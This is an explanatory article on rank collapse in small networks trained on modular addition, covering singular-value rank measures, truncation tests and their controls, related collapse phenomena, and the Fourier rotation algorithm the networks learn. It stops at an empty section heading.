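# Low-rank weights and rank collapse in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks

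## What is rank collapse, and where is it studied?

Rank collapse is a large fall, during training, in the number of directions that a neural network's weight matrix effectively uses. A weight matrix is a table of numbers, adjusted by training, that turns one list of numbers into another. At the start of training, it passes on signals in every available direction, often 128. By the end, in some networks, only about ten directions matter to the output, and an experimenter can delete the rest. The clearest cases come from small networks that learn an exact rule, such as addition modulo a prime number. Researchers like these networks, which have no practical use, because the right answer to every possible question is known, a run is quick to repeat on a single graphics card, and it is sometimes possible to work out the whole computation that the trained weights perform.

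### Directions, singular values and rank

A list of 128 numbers can be pictured as an arrow in 128-dimensional space, just as a list of two numbers can be pictured as an arrow in the plane. A weight matrix turns input arrows into output arrows, and its rank is the number of independent directions among the outputs it can produce. A 128-by-128 matrix of rank 10 maps every input into the same ten-dimensional subspace of the output space. It discards any part of the input that lies along the other 118 input directions.

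The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes these directions explicit. It writes any matrix M as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ is a strength, called a singular value. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. Each term multiplies the amount of the input that lies along v by σ and outputs the result along u. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

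The matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05) turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10), which is ten times as long, and the input (1, −1) into (0.1, −0.1), which is a tenth as long. These are its two directions, with singular values 10 and 0.1, so its rank is 2. The input and output directions are the same here because the matrix is symmetric, but they differ in most weight matrices. Removing the weaker direction changes each entry by only 0.05 and leaves a matrix with 5 in every position, which has rank 1.

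Deleting all but the k strongest directions in this way is called truncation. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank k is closer to the original than the truncated one, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The example also shows why textbook rank is nearly useless for trained networks. It counts a singular value of 0.1 the same as a singular value of 10, and training rarely drives a singular value all the way to zero. Claims about rank collapse therefore rely on some effective count, and the choice of count matters a good deal.

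Training starts from random numbers, and a random matrix has full rank, so if a matrix ends up using only ten directions, that is a result of training. A random matrix would have lower rank only if one of its columns (or rows, if there are fewer of those) fell exactly in the space spanned by the others, which has probability zero for numbers drawn from a continuous distribution. Most of the directions also have non-negligible strength. In a 128-by-194 matrix of independent standard normal entries, the singular values run from roughly 2.6 to roughly 25. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) reports that one network started from a matrix of this kind with an effective rank, a count of directions that accounts for their relative strengths, of 114.6 out of a possible 128.

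### The modular-addition experiment

Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 = 110 wraps round to 13. The whole task consists of 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers. The experimenter picks about 30% of the pairs at random for training and tests the network on all the others, so a score of 100% means that the network adds every unseen pair correctly. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 12 is next to 11, so the network has to learn the structure of the number system from the equations alone.

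Most of the work on weight rank uses a design from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs as training data. The network was small, with a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. Mehendale and Chopra kept these dimensions but changed the modulus to 97. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also uses these dimensions in a modular-addition experiment, although the collapse in its title is a late drop in test accuracy, not a fall in rank.

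The network receives three symbols, a, b and "=", and produces its answer at the position of "=". It uses eight kinds of matrix. The usual description of them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes a transformer as a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it.

- **W_E**, the embedding, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. This list, plus a learned code for the position, is what the residual stream holds at first.
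- **W_Q and W_K** decide where attention goes. In each head, W_Q makes a query of 32 numbers at the "=" position and W_K makes a key of 32 numbers at every position. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets.
- **W_V and W_O** decide what attention moves. W_V extracts 32 numbers from each position, the head averages them using the weights just computed, and W_O converts the average back into 128 numbers and adds it to the stream at "=".
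- **W_in and W_out** belong to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the network that works on one position at a time. W_in spreads the 128 numbers over 512 hidden units, a step called ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and W_out brings the result back to 128 numbers.
- **W_U**, the unembedding, converts the final 128 numbers into one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer.

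These networks are linear except for the ReLU and the attention weights, which is one reason linear tools such as the SVD work so well on them. Nanda and colleagues also left out layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers that would complicate the analysis.

Some studies drop attention. Mehendale and Chopra trained a second network that is just an MLP with 128 hidden units. Its first matrix, W_1, takes both numbers directly as a list of 194 entries, all zero except for a one marking a and another marking b. The hidden units square their inputs, and a second matrix, W_2, turns the results into 97 outputs. This network solves the same problem, but its weights behave quite differently, and several disagreements in the literature arise because studies measured different ones of these two architectures.

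### Memorization, grokking and weight decay

These networks attract attention mainly because of how they learn. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer, also of width 128, on division modulo 97, with half of all equations as training data. Accuracy on those equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. For most of that time, the network had memorized the training equations but did no better than chance on the others. The researchers used the term "grokking" for generalization that comes long after memorization is complete.

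The delay depends on the amount of data. On a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when about 25 to 30% of the data was used for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy tend to rise together, with little delay. In modular addition, training on 30% of the data leaves a long delay. All the transformers that generalized in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments memorized their training pairs within 250 steps, but their onset, the first step with at least 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, depending on the random starting weights.

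Weight decay plays a large part in this. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training signal keeps reinforcing it. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network trained to determine whether the first three digits of a thirty-digit string contain an odd number of 1s. While the network memorizes, it has large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay gradually shrinks the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumps when the last of these disappear.

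In modular addition experiments, the decay is usually part of AdamW, the standard optimizer. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) and a running average v of its square. It moves the weight by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Separately, it multiplies the weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay setting. The usual transformer settings are a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, so the factor is 0.999 per step. After 4,000 steps, a weight that gets no gradient updates shrinks to 2% of its original size. A transformer that has generalized therefore retains almost nothing of its random starting matrices. The MLP of Mehendale and Chopra has a decay setting a hundred times smaller, and such a weight would keep 37% of its size after 100,000 steps.

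Whether grokking needs weight decay depends on the setting. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without some form of regularization, the general term for pressures such as weight decay. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay. In their wider comparison, adding weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most of the other changes they tried, which suggests that it helps greatly but isn't required. The main runs of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 steps, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

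### About ten directions are enough

Once a transformer has generalized, truncating most of its matrices, one at a time, to about ten directions barely changes its outputs. Mehendale and Chopra replaced each matrix by its k strongest directions, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and looked for the smallest k that kept 99% of test accuracy. For the embedding, the unembedding and the two MLP matrices, this k was between 8 and 13, out of 97 to 128 available directions. Keeping 8 to 13 directions also kept the outputs within 10% of their original values. When the same number of directions was chosen at random, accuracy fell to between 1% and 13%. The table gives averages over 14 generalized networks, with the four heads stacked for the attention matrices.

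| Matrix | Directions available | Directions that keep 99% of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 97 | 7.7 |
| W_Q | 32 | 2.6 |
| W_K | 32 | 2.4 |
| W_V | 32 | 10.9 |
| W_O | 128 | 12.8 |
| W_in | 128 | 13.0 |
| W_out | 128 | 8.7 |
| W_U | 98 | 8.8 |

The small numbers for W_Q and W_K are less informative than they look, because only the attention paid from the "=" position affects the answer. That position always holds the same symbol, so each head needs just one query, and W_Q shrinks to four directions, one per head, even in networks that never generalize. W_V is not far from full rank. It takes about 24 of its 32 directions to account for 99% of the sum of its squared singular values, although the network stays accurate when W_V is truncated to 11.

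For the MLP matrices and the unembedding, lower rank does go with generalization. In the seven of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers that memorized the training pairs without generalizing, W_in needed 68 to 84 directions to account for 99% of its squared singular values, against 18 in the networks that generalized. The attention-free MLP fits this pattern poorly. It generalizes perfectly, but its W_1 needs 65 of 128 directions at step 20,000 and 89 at step 100,000 to keep 99% of test accuracy.

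In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues multiplied W_out and W_U to get the 113-by-512 matrix that maps hidden units to answers. They could rebuild this matrix from ten directions with an error under 0.55% of its size. The ten directions were a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies the learned algorithm uses.

### Other phenomena with the same name

Searches for "rank collapse" often turn up a different phenomenon, the tendency of token representations in a deep transformer to become identical. (Tokens are the symbols or word pieces that a transformer processes.) The matrix that collapses there holds the network's internal representation of one input, with one row per token, and contains no weights. The collapse happens from layer to layer, so it can be present before any training.

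Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers. Attention averages over tokens. The more alike the tokens are, the more alike the averages, and the next layer starts from there. To measure the process, they subtracted from every row the single row that best fits them all and took the size of the remainder, which is zero when all tokens are identical. Their bound for L layers with one head each is

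remainder after L layers ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) × (initial remainder)^(3^L)

where β limits the size of the weights and d is the length of the queries and keys. Each layer roughly cubes the remainder. If the first factor equals 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and below one hundred-millionth after three.

Skip connections prevent this collapse in real transformers by carrying each token's old representation past the attention layer unchanged. MLP layers also slow it. Layer normalization may help preserve rank too. Dong and colleagues also argued that it plays no role, since rescaling cannot raise the rank of a matrix, but *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) gives a counterexample in which tokens settle into a stable arrangement of full rank. In trained language models, attention heads often put much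 of their weight on the first token of a text. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), this counteracts the collapse and keeps the representations distinct.

This collapse harms the network, unlike the narrowing of weights in modular addition. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that when tokens are identical at the start of training, the gradients of the queries and keys vanish, so the matrices that could distinguish the tokens get no training signal. Further training may not help. In *Force without transmission* (2026), networks with 12 and 24 layers stayed collapsed for 4,000 more steps in all eight cases of the main study, with attention spread almost evenly over all tokens. Extra loss terms meant to restore the rank failed every time, and only reversing the schedule that had weakened the skip connections worked.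 The standard modular-addition network has a single attention layer with a skip connection around it, so this collapse, which is driven by depth, is unlikely there.

A shallow network can still go through a phase in which its representations look alike. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. Early in training the loss got stuck, the network kept repeating the same symbol, and its representations at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 would mean exactly parallel). Gopalani and Hu distinguish this from the collapse in deep attention stacks because it was absent before training. The similarity fell again as the correct attention pattern formed. When they multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by ten from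 the first step, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6 and the network learned faster. Learning therefore undoes this collapse, whereas the weights in modular addition become lower-rank as the network succeeds. Researchers in continual learning, where a network trains on one task after another, study a related problem in which the network's features can lose dimensions during training.

Finally, weights can shrink almost to zero. Pearce and colleagues note that a network with too much weight decay fails to learn anything, and *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) maps a "collapse" regime at the opposite end of the weight-decay scale from memorization. This failure is easy to mistake for extreme compression. Mehendale and Chopra raised weight decay in steps in one variant of their MLP. At 0.1, all five networks generalized, and W_1 finished with an effective rank of about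 116. At 0.3, the weights shrank almost to zero and the effective rank dropped to 1, the lowest possible value. Test accuracy was 1%, the rate expected from guessing among 97 answers.

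## How is the rank of a trained weight matrix measured?

Researchers count the directions that matter in a weight matrix either by applying a formula to its singular values or by removing directions and running the network again. Exact rank is uninformative because a matrix that started with rank 128 will normally still have rank 128 after training, even when ten directions account for nearly all of its effect.

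### Formulas based on the singular values

The most common substitute, effective rank, comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost rank, and a whole number that jumps from 3 to 2 gives an optimizer no slope to follow. They divided each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares that add up to 1:

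pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

They then took the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Entropy is high when the shares are nearly equal and zero when one share is 1. The singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 sum to 8, so their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of these shares is 1.213, so the effective rank is e^1.213 ≈ 3.36, although the exact rank is 4.

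Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank, so weight decay can't lower the effective rank just by shrinking all the weights in proportion. For the same reason, the effective rank is meaningless when a matrix has shrunk almost to zero, since it depends only on the pattern in the tiny weights that remain. Mehendale and Chopra penalized the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of W_1 in their MLP so heavily that the network learned nothing. The effective rank of W_1 was 1.2 at one penalty strength and 110.8 at a strength about three times greater, with test accuracy around 1% in both cases.

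Later papers use the name "effective rank" for other formulas. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) squares the singular values before computing the shares. This is for continuity with *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024), although the formula in that paper doesn't square them. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the exponential and divides the entropy by the full rank of the matrix.

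Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The participation ratio is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. An energy threshold gives the smallest number of singular directions that together account for a set share, often 95% or 99%, of the sum of squares.

The table gives all of these measures for the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and for a random 128-by-194 matrix like the initial weight matrix of Mehendale and Chopra's MLP. Mehendale and Chopra measured the value of 114.6. The other values for the random matrix follow from the known distribution of singular values in large random matrices.

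| Measure | Formula | 4, 2, 1, 1 | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of σᵢ above zero | 4 | 128 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 3.36 | 114.6 |
| Squared variant | exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), sᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² | 2.28 | about 92 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.77 | about 77 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.375 | about 39 |
| Energy threshold, 99% | smallest k with s₁ + … + sₖ ≥ 0.99 | 4 | about 114 |
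| Entropy over full rank | (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / full rank | 0.30 | 0.037 |

A stable rank of 39 out of 128 is not a sign of rank collapse, because an untrained matrix has the same stable rank. An effective rank of 39 would be a large drop from the untrained value. The same name can refer to different formulas, so numbers from different papers can't be compared without checking which formula each paper used.

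The order of the values in the table is no accident. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial on counting the dimensions of a dataset, shows that several such counts belong to one family. Applied to the shares of the squared singular values, the family is

n(α) = (Σ sᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, every nonzero share counts as 1, so n(α) is the exact rank. It approaches the squared variant of effective rank as α approaches 1, equals the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches the stable rank as α grows without limit. A larger α puts more emphasis on the strongest directions, and n(α) never rises as α increases, so for every matrix, each of these counts is at most as large as the one before it. The unsquared effective rank is at least as large as the squared variant, because squaring exaggerates the differences between singular values.

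Del Giudice recommends α = 1 for general use and considers the limit that corresponds to stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. Stable rank depends only on the sum and the largest of the squared singular values, so squared singular values of 2, 2, 0, 0 and of 2, 1, 1, 0 both give a stable rank of 2.

The choice of measure also affects how large a fall in rank appears. Truong trained small MLPs with a learned embedding on addition modulo 59, and compared the embedding when test accuracy first reached 90% with the embedding after much longer training. The squared effective rank fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.6, the participation ratio by 2.2 and the stable rank by 1.4 to 1.7. In the one weight-decay setting where the effective rank didn't fall, neither did the other two. So the choice of measure didn't affect whether the rank fell, but the same fall could be reported as more than half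 or as a third.

Percentages are especially misleading for the version used by Yunis and colleagues, because entropy is a logarithm. If a matrix goes from 128 equal singular values to 64, its effective rank halves but its entropy drops by only 14%. Dividing by the full rank also leaves matrices of different sizes on different scales. The highest possible value for a matrix of full rank R is ln(R)/R, which is 0.108 for R = 32 and 0.038 for R = 128. A plot that compares layers of different widths will therefore show differences caused by size rather than training, and Yunis and colleagues attribute a block-like pattern in one of their plots to the different layer sizes. This doesn't affect their curves for a single matrix over time.

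Energy thresholds are easier to interpret but sensitive to the cut-off. In the generalized transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, about 9 directions hold 95% of the embedding's energy, and about 30 hold 99%. DeMoss and colleagues apply a similar threshold to the singular values themselves rather than their squares, which gives higher counts. For the example singular values 4, 2, 1, 1, a 90% threshold requires two directions with squares and all four without.

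### Counting by deletion

None of these formulas takes the rest of the network into account. A weak direction can matter if later layers amplify it, and a strong direction is useless if no input ever points along it. A more direct method is to truncate the matrix and run the network again. Mehendale and Chopra define two counts this way. The first, d_0.99, is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the network's test accuracy. The other, d_out, is the smallest k that keeps the outputs within 10% of the originals:

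‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 × ‖f‖

Here f lists every output for every test input, f_k lists the same outputs after truncation, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, they first subtract each input's average logit from its logits. This removes shifts common to all of an input's logits, which don't affect the predicted probabilities.

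Before a network has generalized, d_0.99 is hard to interpret because the 99% is relative to the network's current accuracy. At step 10,000, the MLP gets 37% of the test pairs right, so its d_0.99 is the number of directions needed to keep 99% of that 37%. For a transformer that has memorized its training pairs and scores 8% on the rest, d_0.99 means very little. d_out can be used at any stage, even before training.

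DeMoss and colleagues instead judge truncation by the change in the loss. To find out how small a file could hold a working version of the network, they truncated all the matrices together at a shared threshold, rounded the remaining numbers, and accepted the result if the loss changed by less than a set tolerance. In most of their plots the tolerance is 1, which is loose for the usual average cross-entropy. A network that starts with a loss near zero could end up giving the correct answer a typical probability of about 37%. This tolerance suits an estimate of file size better than a count of the directions that a network uses.

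### How growing margins lower the count

Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so a deletion can change all 97 outputs and leave accuracy at 100%, as long as the correct answer still has the largest output for every input. How much the outputs can change before the network gets an input wrong depends on that input's margin, the gap between the output for the correct answer and the largest output for a wrong one.

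Suppose that the correct answer scores 0.30 and the best wrong answer 0.20, a margin of 0.10. An experimenter deletes the 40 weakest directions, which lowers the correct score by 0.10 and raises the wrong one by 0.05. The wrong answer then scores higher, 0.25 to 0.20, so the 40 directions appear to be necessary. After several thousand more training steps, the two scores are 0.60 and 0.13. The same deletion changes them by the same amounts as before, to 0.50 and 0.18, and the prediction stays correct. If most inputs behave like this one, d_0.99 drops by about 40, even though the deleted directions contribute as much to the outputs as they did before.

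This happens only if the margin grows relative to the disturbance. If training only doubled every output, the margin and the disturbance would both double, and d_0.99 would stay the same.

In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, the d_0.99 of W_1 fell from about 110 to 65 of 128 directions between step 12,500, around the onset, and step 20,000. Over the same steps, the median margin rose from 0.105 to 0.470. But d_out barely changed, from 122.4 at step 11,000 to 122.3 at step 20,000, so the outputs depended on nearly all the directions throughout. The fall in d_0.99 reflected only how far the predictions were from flipping. The same thing happened on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

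The loss function explains why d_out is so high here. Training minimizes the mean-squared error between this MLP's outputs and targets that are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. Written as a sum of waves, such a target contains every frequency in equal strength, so the network needs all of them to match it, even though a few would be enough to rank the correct answer first. Mehendale and Chopra calculate that removing one frequency from a network that matches its targets changes its outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. A looser limit wouldn't lower d_out much, because by the same calculation, removing half of the 48 frequencies would change the outputs by about 70%.

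In the transformer, d_out ends about as low as d_0.99, so margins can't account for the low counts there.

d_out has a weakness of its own, since its 10% is relative to the total size of the outputs. If the strongest part of the outputs grows and the rest stays the same, the rest becomes a smaller share of the total and d_out falls, though nothing has been removed. This may be part of what happened when Mehendale and Chopra trained the MLP with cross-entropy. Its d_out was about 120 at the onset and fell to between 70 and 81 much later, in a phase that they link to growth of the leading directions. The limit matters in this case as well. At the lower of the two learning rates, the final count was 81 with the limit at 10% and 100 with the limit at 5%.

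### Four measures of one matrix

Different measures of rank can differ widely for the same matrix. The table gives four measures for W_1 in the main MLP, trained with mean-squared error, averaged over 15 networks. The stable ranks follow from the matrix's Frobenius norm and its largest singular value. An untrained network has no meaningful d_0.99, because its accuracy is at chance.

| Measure of W_1 | Untrained | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 |
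|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 114.6 | 114.4 | 104.0 |
| Stable rank | about 39 | about 43 | about 24 |
| d_0.99 | – | 64.9 | 89.1 |
| d_out | 116.4 | 122.3 | 127.3 |

Test accuracy is 100% at both of the later steps. Between those steps, the stable rank nearly halves, the effective rank falls by 9%, d_out rises slightly and d_0.99 rises by more than a third. A researcher who used only one of these measures could report a collapse, a mild decline or an expansion, depending on the measure.

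Taken together, the 65 largest singular values grew by about half, and the largest one doubled. The other 63 stayed about the same size. Effective rank and stable rank fell because the strongest directions grew relative to the rest, even though no direction disappeared.

The rise in d_0.99 has the same cause, but here the disturbance from deleting the weak directions grew faster than the margin. A hidden unit's input is h + r, where h comes from the strong directions and r from the weak ones. Squaring it gives h² + 2hr + r², so deleting the weak directions removes 2hr + r². The term 2hr grows with h even if r stays the same. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the change in the outputs due to this term nearly doubled, while the median margin grew by only 30%. Truncation to the top 65 directions gave 99% accuracy at the earlier step and 58% at the later one.

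In a further experiment, Mehendale and Chopra split the inputs to the hidden units at the end of training into the part within the top d_0.99 directions and the part outside them, then added random noise to one part at a time. Noise 30% as large as the input reduced accuracy to 92% when they added it inside the top directions and to 71% when they added it outside. So d_0.99 can establish at most that a network doesn't need the remaining directions for accuracy, and noise in those directions can still badly disrupt it.

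### Controls

Any count has to be compared with the count in networks that haven't learned the rule. The MLP's d_out of 122 out of 128 is above the untrained network's 116 and close to the 123 of a network trained on randomly shuffled answers, so it isn't evidence that learning the rule narrowed the matrix. In the seven transformers that memorized without generalizing, the d_out of W_in ended between 26 and 37 out of 128, compared with about 14 in the transformers that generalized. Without this comparison, a value of 30 could be mistaken for rank collapse, though it is ordinary for a network that gets nearly all the test questions wrong.

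For each of those seven matrices, the 99% energy count is more than twice d_out. The gap probably comes from the inputs to W_in. The embedding and attention confine these inputs to relatively few directions, so much of the matrix's energy lies in directions where the inputs have only small components.

Yunis and colleagues trained an MLP to classify small photographs, once with the true labels and once, as a control, with random ones. Both versions reached zero training error, but the inner layers had a much lower rank with the true labels. Fitting the training data is therefore not enough to produce low rank, at least in that network.

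If any k directions worked as well as the strongest k, a low count would show only that the layer has spare capacity. Mehendale and Chopra tested this with random selections of the singular directions and with random subspaces, which need not align with any of those directions. In the transformer, keeping the top 13 directions of W_in gave 99.8% accuracy, compared with 3.5% for a random selection and 12.5% for a random subspace. Keeping the weakest 13 gave 5.5%, the same as the equivalent test on W_out, because both tests in effect switch off the whole MLP block.

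The control is weaker in the attention-free MLP, where the count is 89 out of 128 directions. A random 89-dimensional subspace gave 23% accuracy, and the 89 weakest directions gave 28%. But the 89 strongest and 89 weakest directions have 50 in common, so comparing them isn't very informative.

These tests truncate one matrix at a time, and small errors in several layers could add up. Yunis and colleagues tested this in four larger networks, on tasks from image classification to language modelling. They deleted half of the singular values in every matrix except the last, simultaneously. When they deleted the smaller half, the loss stayed close to the full network's. This is reassuring, but keeping half the directions is a much milder cut than keeping 13 out of 128, as in the transformer.

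The last control varies the accuracy threshold. For W_1 at step 100,000, reaching 90% of the accuracy takes 80 directions and reaching 99.9% takes 93, so the conclusion doesn't depend on using 99%. The training step affects the count more, as the rise from 65 to 89 shows, and a value measured at the onset may still be falling.

### Which matrix to measure

Different weights can produce the same computation, most clearly in attention. The score between two positions with contents x and y is x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ, so it depends on the weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying one column of W_Q by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_K by 10 leaves every score the same but changes the singular values of both matrices. If each matrix had two perpendicular columns of equal length, its effective rank would drop from 2 to 1.36. It is therefore better to measure the rank of the product when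 studying what the network computes. The separate matrices are the natural choice for studying training, because the optimizer acts on them directly.

A product can also have far fewer directions than its factors if one matrix writes to directions that the next one doesn't read. The 113-by-512 matrix that Nanda and colleagues rebuilt from ten directions was such a product, W_out times W_U. Two matrices can be combined this way only if nothing nonlinear comes between them, so the ReLU between W_in and W_out prevents combining those two.

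The choice of which matrix to measure can reverse a result. As Truong recounts, AlQuabeh and colleagues tracked an embedding E, the first layer W after it, and the product EW under weak weight decay. The rank of E stayed largely stable while W and EW compressed, so a study of E alone would have missed the compression. The choice also matters when comparing the transformer with the attention-free MLP. The MLP has no separate embedding, and its W_1 serves as both E and W, so the fairest comparison is between W_1 and a product of the transformer's matrices.

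The measured rank also depends on how the attention heads' matrices are combined. Each of the four heads has its own 128-by-32 matrix W_V. Stacking these vertically gives a 512-by-32 matrix with rank at most 32, while placing them side by side gives a 128-by-128 matrix with rank up to 128. Mehendale and Chopra give a maximum of 32 for W_V, which implies vertical stacking, and a maximum of 128 for W_O. Their results of "24 of 32" for W_V and "21 of 128" for W_O therefore differ partly because of how the heads were combined.

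A researcher can measure the rank of the trained matrix W or of its change since initialization, W − W₀. Without weight decay, the random starting matrix W₀ stays in the weights, so W can look full-rank even if training changed it in only a few directions. The change is more informative in that case, and some studies truncate it instead of W.

With strong weight decay, it is better to measure the rank of W without subtracting the initial matrix W₀. After training, W is roughly cW₀ + L, where L is what the network learned and c is the fraction of W₀ that remains. If c is close to zero, as in the standard transformer, W is already almost equal to L. Subtracting W₀ would give roughly L − W₀, which looks full-rank because W₀ is random. For intermediate values of c, it makes sense to measure the rank of W − cW₀.

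In the attention-free MLP, what remains of the initial weights W₀ is too small to explain why W_1 keeps so many directions. After 100,000 steps, c is about 0.37, and the singular values of what remains of W₀ are at most about 9, whereas the 63 weaker directions of the trained W_1 have a typical singular value of about 43.

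## Why does modular addition need so few directions?

A transformer that has learned modular addition needs few directions because it adds numbers by rotating them around circles. Each circle uses two directions in a weight matrix, and four or five circles are enough to pick out the right answer. The task doesn't require so few directions, since Mehendale and Chopra's attention-free MLP solves the same problem using almost every direction it has.

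### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the transformer's method from its weights. The transformer places the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1 the numbers appear in their usual order, like hours on a clock face, and at k = 2 each number is two places further round than the one before. The transformer adds two numbers by adding their angles. This works because a full turn returns an angle to the same point, just as adding p leaves a number unchanged modulo p. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle in opposite directions, so an odd prime p has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 48 for p = 97 and 56 for p = 113.

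The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are its two coordinates on the circle. It combines the coordinates of a and b using the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers supply the products. For every possible answer c, the output weights then compute

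cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This last step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored in the weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. The network repeats this calculation at several frequencies, called its key frequencies, and adds the results.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each number is 51.4° further round than the one before. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and 6 has coordinates (0.623, −0.782). The identities give

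cosine: (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22

sine: (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows each answer's score at the three frequencies that exist modulo 7, and two of the sums.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
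| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but its lead over its neighbours is only 0.38. A second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because answers close to 2 on the first circle are further from it on the second. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same score.

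At larger moduli, a single frequency is nearly useless in practice. With one frequency modulo 113, the correct answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.9985. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies a comfortable lead takes. They assumed that the output is an exact sum of cosines at m frequencies drawn at random. For modulus n, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

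m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and even odds of success (ρ = 0.5), four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and eight for a modulus of 10,000. The number of frequencies in the trained transformers also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The bound doesn't explain why training discards the other frequencies.

### Two directions per frequency

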